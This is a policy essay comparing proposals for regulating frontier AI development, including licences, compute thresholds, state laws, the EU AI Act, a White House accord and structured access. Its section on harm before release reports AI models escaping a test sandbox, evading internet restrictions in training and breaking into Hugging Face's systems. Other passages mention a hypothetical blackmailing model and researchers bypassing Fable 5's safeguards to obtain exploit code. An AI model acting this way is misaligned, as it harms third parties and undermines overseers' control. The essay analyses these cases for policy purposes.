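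*Certified Safe* also draws on the history of drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. More than 100 people died. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Inspectors were able to collect the remaining 234 gallons of the 1937 medicine, but nobody could collect every copy of a model's weights after publication. The argument for testing before release is therefore, if anything, stronger for an open-weight model than for a drug.

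The comparison is weaker for the tests themselves. Toxicologists knew how to find out whether the medicine was poisonous, and engineers know a great deal about why aircraft crash. *Certified Safe* says the main difficulties with its own approach include writing a complete list of requirements for a safe model and devising experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. MIRI makes much the same point in arguing for a ceiling. Until researchers solve these problems, an approval would show only that the model had passed the tests available at the time. That would still be useful for dangers that testers know how to look for, such as help with cyberattacks.

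### Regulating companies instead of models

ControlAI and *Certified Safe* both use training compute to decide which models need approval. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say they think compute is a poor criterion and propose regulating large AI developers as businesses instead.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming, and better still when it ran longer before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many leading models at programming, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. A rule based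 only on training compute doesn't account for what a model gains from extra computation during use.

The training total is open to dispute because developers now do a good deal of training after pre-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan put this later training at 10 to 20% of the total, and many observers expect the share to grow. If the imagined model's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP covered only pre-training, and later training made up 20% of the total, the total would be 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the 10^25 threshold. It would reach the threshold if later training made up 37%.

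Another question is whether to count the computation a developer spends on generating artificial training text, or on a run that fails and has to restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think these questions are unanswerable, but different states might answer them differently, and a company close to the threshold would have reason to prefer the method that kept it below.

One proposal would apply the rules to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, passes a certain amount. It estimates that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The rules could then cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of secret training methods or an employee's sabotage of safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as businesses, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. Americans for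 Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommends overseeing developers rather than individual models, arguing that a system's abilities now come from several models, the software around them and the computing power behind them.

Whether this would control development depends on what the covered companies have to do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on that. Companies that reach the same spending threshold might have to publish a report, or they might have to ask permission before every large training run.

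The main objection is that a spending trigger would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. For example, a model that took about 4.4 million chip-hours to train would cost just under $9 million if chips rented for $2 an hour, far too little to trigger rules meant for a few very large companies. A model of that size may be harmless today, but better training methods keep increasing what a developer can do with the same money. A small company could also start from somebody else's open weights and spend even less.

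How well a spending trigger works depends on what the rules are for. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the main task for now is arguably to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A spending trigger suits that purpose well, since new dangers will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most. It does much less to stop those dangers from spreading to developers that spend less, so a government would still need rules about models or their use. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for both kinds of rules but want to give them less emphasis.

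### Existing rules and the proposals compared

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not give officials the power to forbid a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, does not either. The table compares these laws and the accord with the proposals.

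| Rule | What triggers it | The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP model | What it touches | Who could forbid a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's training licence (proposed) | 10^25 FLOP | Below, at 63% | Training | The regulator |
| ControlAI's compute licence (proposed) | A data centre above 10^17 operations a second | Its data centre needs a licence | Training, through the chips | The regulator, indirectly, by refusing the data centre a licence |
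| *Certified Safe* (proposed) | A large compute threshold | Depends on the number chosen | Training, release and the period after | The regulator |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger (proposed) | A company's yearly spending | Depends on who trains it | Depends on the duties | Depends on the duties |
| EU rules on uses | The purpose of the AI system | Size makes no difference | Use, and the sale of systems for that use | No official |
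| EU rules on general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP as a sign that the model is general-purpose | Above, at 63 times the figure | Mainly release | No official |
| Further EU rules for the largest models | 10^25 FLOP | Below, at 63% | Training and release | No official |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 FLOP, with revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Below, at about 6% | Training and release | No official |
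| White House Accord | A company's signature | Covered only if a signatory built it and it counts as a frontier model | Training, release and the period after | Only the company itself |

### The two halves of the EU AI Act

The AI Act contains one set of rules about what people do with AI and another about general-purpose models. The rules on uses ban a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. They also set conditions for "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applicants and judging who should get a loan. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the conditions take effect later.

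These rules do not depend on how much computation went into a model. A loan-scoring system that a bank built on the imagined model would count as high-risk even though the model is well below 10^25 FLOP. A model ten times larger that people used only to write poems would face none of the high-risk conditions, but its developer would have to meet the strictest rules on general-purpose models.

Those rules come in two levels. The imagined model would probably fall under the lower level, so its developer would have to document the model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data before offering it in the EU. Further duties, such as testing for serious risks, begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would put it over that threshold.

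A company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold, so officials may hear about a training run before it ends, but the company doesn't need their permission for it. Their power to restrict or recall a model applies to the European market, though it may still influence training at any company that expects to sell there.

### Three state laws

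In July 2026 Illinois became the third American state with a law on frontier developers, after California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing the same basic template. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the most demanding parts of the Illinois act do not apply until 2028.

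*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's act, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan has to explain how they decide that a model has become dangerous and how they protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model.

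The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore leaves discrimination, fraud by a human user and most other everyday harms to other rules.

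Illinois requires frontier developers, including those below the revenue limit, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days.

Illinois stands apart in requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and must explain every way the company has failed to comply. The company must then publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

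These laws combine a compute threshold with a test of the company's size, so they partly follow Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. But the size test is based on revenue rather than spending, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still avoid the requirements to publish a plan and be audited.

The penalties are also modest. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company above the revenue limit, $3 million is less than 0.6% of yearly revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. A published report on its failures may give a large developer a stronger incentive to comply than the fines do.

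A company can meet all of these duties and still train a model that it has itself assessed as dangerous, as long as it follows its published plan. The state laws give officials and the public information about development, which Anderljung and colleagues also wanted, but they do not require the licence. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.

### The White House Accord

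The federal administration has mostly relied on voluntary commitments, although in June 2026 it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, as Fortune (2026) reported. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September.

Mascellino describes four layers of checks in the accord. The company monitors its models during training and after release for dangerous abilities and for signs that they are breaking into computer systems. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the fixes.

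On paper, this proposal reaches further into training than the state laws do, because a company is supposed to monitor a model during training. The board could stop the training run if it disliked what it heard. But the decision would still be the company's, and its directors also have to consider the risk of falling behind competitors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formal self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

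The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they accepted. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

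Verifying that a company has hired an auditor is easy, but the audit's value depends on what the auditor measures. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company that sets low goals for its controls can pass with weak ones. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help if those standards are demanding. In Illinois, auditors will instead compare a company's conduct with duties set by statute, and the public will see at least part of the result.

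A company that misses the December deadlines will be embarrassed but not fined. The accord says that turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so without adding other requirements, a company could be penalized for skipping its audit, but it still wouldn't need anyone's permission to start its next training run.

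## The argument for regulating uses and leaving training free

No American official can forbid a training run, and some writers think that is right. They want governments to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients, and to leave companies free to train the models. Koonin (2026) argues for much of this view in detail in *Regulating AI Development*. He is a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former science official at the US Department of Energy.

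### Koonin's distinction

Koonin argues that people who call on governments to "regulate AI" confuse two different things. One is the use of AI within a country, in areas such as hiring, lending, medicine and policing. Governments can regulate this because the bank or hospital using the AI is on their territory, and many already do, for instance through the EU AI Act's rules on uses. Koonin does not object to such regulation.

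Researchers in dozens of countries are developing ever more capable models with published methods and chips on general sale, so no single government can decide what AI will be able to do. Koonin thinks that confusing control of development with control of use misleads policymakers, because success in regulating use makes regulating development look achievable.

He accepts that advanced AI is a legitimate cause for concern, but he sees three obstacles to governments controlling its training: inspectors would struggle to detect a forbidden training run, countries would have strong reasons to cheat, and the public would not want to give up the benefits.

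### Why countries would cheat

Koonin argues that states keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. His main example is climate policy. Governments signed agreements in Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, and then some withdrew, some quietly changed their targets and others let emissions rise. The costs of cutting emissions fall immediately on particular industries at home, while the benefits come later and go partly to countries that did nothing.

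Koonin expects an agreement on AI to be even harder to keep. AI helps with intelligence gathering, cyber operations and military logistics, so a country that held back would risk its security as well as its income. The temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more useful in war. Compliance would also be uneven, because outsiders can see fairly well what companies do in a democracy with open research and independent courts, but not what a secretive state does. A treaty might therefore restrain the countries that worry him least.

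This argument depends on what governments think they would gain by winning the race. In the race that Koonin describes, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Scher and colleagues expect the race to end differently. If a superintelligence would escape its builder's control, winning would be as bad as losing, and each government would want to stop, provided it could be sure the other had stopped too. Koonin's argument does not cover that case. Niall Ferguson, who wrote a companion paper for Hoover, also draws on nuclear history but concludes that the United States and China should move quickly towards arms control for AI.

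So far, the American government has behaved much as Koonin would predict. President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft of his June 2026 order on testing frontier models because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership. The version he signed was voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

### Why the public would object

Nuclear weapons have one main purpose, so most countries gave up little their citizens wanted when they agreed not to build them. AI already helps doctors read scans, chemists find drugs and forecasters predict the weather. Koonin concludes that cancer specialists, farmers, teachers and eventually patients would oppose a limit on development, and that no government could resist all of them for long.

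Much of his list would still be possible under the MIRI draft, which allows for medical and scientific applications. The losses would be mainly in areas where people rely on general-purpose models, such as programming and individual tutoring. Those losses would be large, but smaller than losing AI as a whole.

Koonin also thinks public hostility to AI would not sustain a limit, because people mostly object to how others use AI, such as in policing or hiring, and not to the United States leading in development. He counts complaints about AI's energy consumption among these objections to use. That classification is doubtful, because data centres both train and run models, so a town that blocks a data centre reduces the capacity for both.

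### What Koonin would do instead

Koonin still wants governments to oversee developers. He would require frontier labs operating in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety test results and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He takes the idea partly from bank examiners, who stay in constant contact with a bank and can make it fix problems before they become public crises. He prefers this to requiring approval before release, which he thinks implies an ability to stop AI that no single country has.

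A power to require fixes is a mild form of control over development. It could change the conditions under which developers train models, though not who may train them. It also shares a weakness that Koonin finds in bank-style supervision. Banks have to put up with examiners because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI company could move abroad. Few companies would leave to avoid keeping records, but Koonin worries that record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater".

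In the rest of his programme, he assumes that dangerous models will exist whatever governments do. He would protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, guard model weights against theft and pay for interpretability research, the study of what a model has learned and how it will behave. He also wants the United States to stay ahead because he thinks democratic countries are more likely to hold developers to account.

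Internationally, Koonin would seek agreements only on the worst applications: weapons that kill without meaningful human control, AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons, and AI attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. These could cause enormous harm and have few legitimate uses, so countries would give up little by banning them. His model is DNA order screening, in which companies that make DNA check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Most of these agreements would restrict what AI is used for. But he also suggests targeting AI systems designed to develop biological or chemical agents autonomously, and a ban on those could cover building them as well as using them.

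Congress has since considered a stronger power than he recommends. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (GovTech, 2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that singled out AI development and would pre-empt state laws on it for three years.

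### The model as a general-purpose tool

Koonin's main objection to controlling development is that it would fail. Three years earlier, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that such control would be dangerous even if it worked. He began the essay as a critical review of the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues.

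Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that such a model will never help with anything harmful, just as nobody can make a pen that can't write a blackmail note. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to limit people to a restricted service instead of the model itself. The few companies that hold the full model would then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments supposed to supervise them. Rivals would try to steal the weights, and people who wanted power would try to get jobs at those companies. A board that licensed development would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

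Howard thinks licensing is a mistake in either of two possible futures. If AI turns out to be important but manageable, ordinary liability law can deal with people who misuse it, so licensing is an unnecessary nuisance. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing hands it to a small group.

Howard would regulate AI at the point of use. Governments would regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and, in some cases, pass a safety check first. If DNA printers could help someone make a pathogen, he would secure the printers, which is a big job but much smaller than policing every computer. In a later passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard added that if the law held the makers of general tools liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make such tools.

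Howard's fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and Hadshar and Davidson have a similar fear about a single Western project. But it is a weaker objection to a licence that many companies could obtain. Leaving training unregulated doesn't remove the danger, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Howard's solution is to publish the weights so that everyone has the full model. Koonin agrees with him about training but wants American developers to guard their weights.

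Investors have taken up the same position. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. He adds that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated law, but startups can't. His point about lawyers may still be right even though his firm invests in technology startups and would gain from lighter rules on them.

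A former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues more than three million radio licences, supports the point about competition but reaches a different conclusion. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that licence holders used their economic power to wear down the public duties attached to their licences. He would prefer standards for the effects of all AI systems, whatever their size, enforced by a new federal agency. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gives off a weak radio signal. The FCC limits the interference the toy may cause and leaves its design to the manufacturer. The manufacturer still has to meet that limit, rather than the child who plays with the toy, so a rule about effects can apply to makers.

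### A hiring tool

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs at a company, and its software picks 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interview. The selection rate is 12% for men and 8% for women. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if one group's rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. The women's rate here is two thirds of the men's, so the company would have to explain the difference.

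A rule about use can deal with bias in hiring directly. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six open models on recruitment tasks and found that explicitly labelling a person's demographic group was the main cause of bias. They propose that employers carry out an audit, including the four-fifths test, before using such a model. An employer that failed could change the software, remove the labels or go back to reading applications.

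A limit on training would almost certainly not address the problem. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of MIRI's ceiling, which is the lowest limit proposed so far. A model of that size can sort applications. Older and larger models would also remain available.

More powerful models also aren't always more biased. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on pairs of applications, with more than 24,000 pairs of postings for each model. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and in 2026 there was no measurable gap. Small gaps can matter when few applicants are selected. A tool that selected 10% of white applicants and 7.88% of Black applicants would narrowly fail the four-fifths test. On these figures, halting development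 in 2023 would have left employers with a more biased model.

Existing law applies to hiring software, but it is not yet clear who is legally responsible for it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday, a company whose software helps employers sort applications. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, which was brought under a 1967 federal statute. In June, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday replies that it "made none of the decisions" and that each customer switches on and configures the features. If courts accept that argument, applicants might have to sue hundreds of employers separately.

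Legislators can settle part of this question. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills 2026). New York City can fine companies up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on hiring tools, but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Regulating use is feasible, as Koonin says, but the rules still have to be enforced.

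Regulating uses can also be expensive, because a rule on uses can affect every employer in a state, while a rule on developers affects only a handful of companies. Texas lawmakers seriously considered one such bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to a job, a loan or other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that only used AI. The exemption did not cover larger employers.

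The hiring example shows that some harms depend entirely on what people use a model for. It isn't an argument against using a ceiling or a licence to address other dangers, and Anderljung and colleagues never offered their proposal as a cure for biased hiring. Liability also suits this case because the employer is known, the applicants can come forward and a court can award them money, but all of that would help little after an engineered pandemic.

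### Harm before anyone outside has access

Howard makes a much stronger claim than Koonin. He writes in his essay that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He reasons that a model only turns some numbers into others, so it can do no harm until somebody connects it to a system that acts on the results.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realised its test was responsible. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face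 breach* (2026).

Rules on access would have made no difference, since no customer had access. A rule on purposes would have helped little, because the purpose was to find out how dangerous the models were, which most people want developers to do. California's law on frontier developers didn't require a report either. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

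Howard could answer that testing a model is a way of using it, which is a fair description of the July test. But the problem had already appeared in training. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks on a computer and an algorithm strengthens the behavior that scored well. OpenAI found that models had got around its restrictions on internet access during such training in May. If such training counts as use, rules on use have to cover it, and the policy no longer leaves training free.

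People who want development controlled can also point to misalignment, which rules on users do little to address. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that might blackmail the person using it. A law telling that person to use the model responsibly would be absurd. Howard also wrote that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. That reassurance looks weak now that OpenAI warns that, without enough safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems.

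The incident is good evidence for rules about how developers isolate, monitor and secure their models before release, but weaker evidence for rules about who may train them. MIRI's ceiling would have prevented it, but only by ruling out nearly every current frontier model. A training licence would have helped if it had required better isolation, but a regulator would have had to think of that in advance.

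This case supports Koonin's proposal more than Howard's, because Koonin's examiners would see incident records from inside the company. About six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access in May and the attack on Hugging Face, long enough for an examiner to demand changes. But the records would have contained only what OpenAI's staff had noticed and written down. One team saw some of the warning signs in late May, and the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July still did not understand what those signs meant.

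## Deciding who may use a model that already exists

Rules on hiring software apply to employers who already have the software. A company or government can also act earlier, by choosing who gets a model. People who favour this approach would let developers train what they like but restrict who can use the finished model. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their strongest models. In June 2026 the US government began helping to choose their customers, and the episode is the best evidence so far of how this kind of control works and how it can go wrong.

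### Separating the tool from the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the approach and worked out its logic. AI researchers who worried about misuse were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane thought this question was too narrow, because a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer who can only publish or withhold the file must let people use the model for any purpose or not at all. Microsoft researchers had faced this problem with their chatbot DialoGPT. They worried that it would write offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users then got no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them all of the model's replies, including offensive ones.

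A hosted service avoids this problem because customers can use the model while the developer keeps the file. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building. The developer needs controls on use, which determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could vet customers and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis tool, instead of removing medical text from the training data. The developer also needs controls on modification, since a user who could retrain the model or build a copy could remove the other restrictions. Hosting also lets the developer withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

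An early example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. OpenAI required its approval both for customers to use the model and for the products they built on it. It had commercial as well as safety reasons for this. Critics of structured access objected that it centralises power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that it doesn't have to, because governments could regulate decisions about access, or developers could let someone else make those decisions.

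### What the written rules forbid

Developers usually list prohibited uses in an acceptable-use policy, which the terms of service or the model's licence make legally binding. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, while that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, but only seven mentioned weapons. The weapons figure may be low partly because Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording was nearly identical.

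Developers also used some restrictions for purposes that had little to do with safety, such as keeping out competitors or particular industries. They alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced the rules. Klyman argues that enforcement is difficult in practice and that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses. Enforcement was even harder for the twelve developers that had published the weights of their main model, because they could not close the account of somebody running a downloaded copy.

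The EU's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies but not to enforce them. China required companies to act against users who broke the law by warning them, limiting what they could do or cutting them off. Chinese guidance from February 2024 listed 31 risks that developers had to prohibit, including the subversion of state power. A system built to block malware can block political speech just as easily, so what it blocks depends largely on who writes the list of prohibited uses.

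### One model under two names

A written policy doesn't prevent misuse by itself, so developers check requests automatically and, for the most sensitive work, check customers too. Anthropic combined both kinds of check in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they use the same underlying model and cost the same. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes.

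The safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers and block them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the version from June, explains that the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 are similar. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the system can pause an answer midway while a larger model reviews the conversation, and that a suspicious request can lead to a review of the customer's other conversations.

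An example with invented numbers shows why the same model might need two sets of safeguards. Suppose users send a million requests, 100 of them from would-be attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests but also 1% of everyone else's. It stops 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. Many of the innocent ones will come from security staff, because looking for a flaw is much the same work whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

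Better classifiers reduce the problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. That reduction would still leave about 4,500 blocked requests in the example. Anthropic can also vet customers. Once it has verified that a customer is a hospital's security team, it can relax the filter for that team and keep it for everyone else. It then has to trust the hospital to protect its passwords and the employees to be honest.

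### The executive order of 2 June

The US government became involved because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from wide release in April. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

Under the order, officials would test models' cyber abilities in secret and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualify. A developer could then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days (90 in an earlier draft) before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer could work with officials to select those partners. The public would get access after the partners.

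The order also contains a licensing clause, but it only prevents anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing of the development or release of new models. Agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that the clause does not address export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

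### The suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut every customer out of both models but kept its other models available.

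The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises David Sacks's account of the government's position, which was that the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model.

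Anthropic replied that its own tests found nothing unusual in what Fable 5 had done. In those tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code, including the small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But it named the models, which gives outsiders something to check, while the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

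### The legal basis

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it imposed an "is informed" requirement, under which Commerce can write confidentially to a single company to say that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from every country, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. It did not apply to Americans or lawful permanent residents.

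Whether Commerce had the power to do this depends mainly on what counts as an export. Sending a model's weights abroad would probably count. Letting a foreign employee work with the weights in California probably would too, because American law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a customer in Paris who asks Fable a question never receives the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

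Commerce could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay is sceptical of this argument. The deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were unreliable, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered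 it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

### How the restrictions ended

*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government approved all of the group's members, who numbered about 20, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

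Commerce withdrew its licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. OpenAI's limits ended on 9 July, when it released GPT-5.6 to the public.

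| From (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | A small group of cyber-defence partners | Unreleased |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 approved organisations |
| 1 July | Public | Selected US institutions, with wider access under discussion | About 20 approved organisations |
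| 9 July | Public | Selected US institutions, with wider access under discussion | Public |

Officials gave different accounts of their role. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Eight days later a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both statements can be true, since Anthropic had received a legal order and OpenAI only a request. But OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's best models were off the market, so it could easily guess that refusing might lead to a similar order.

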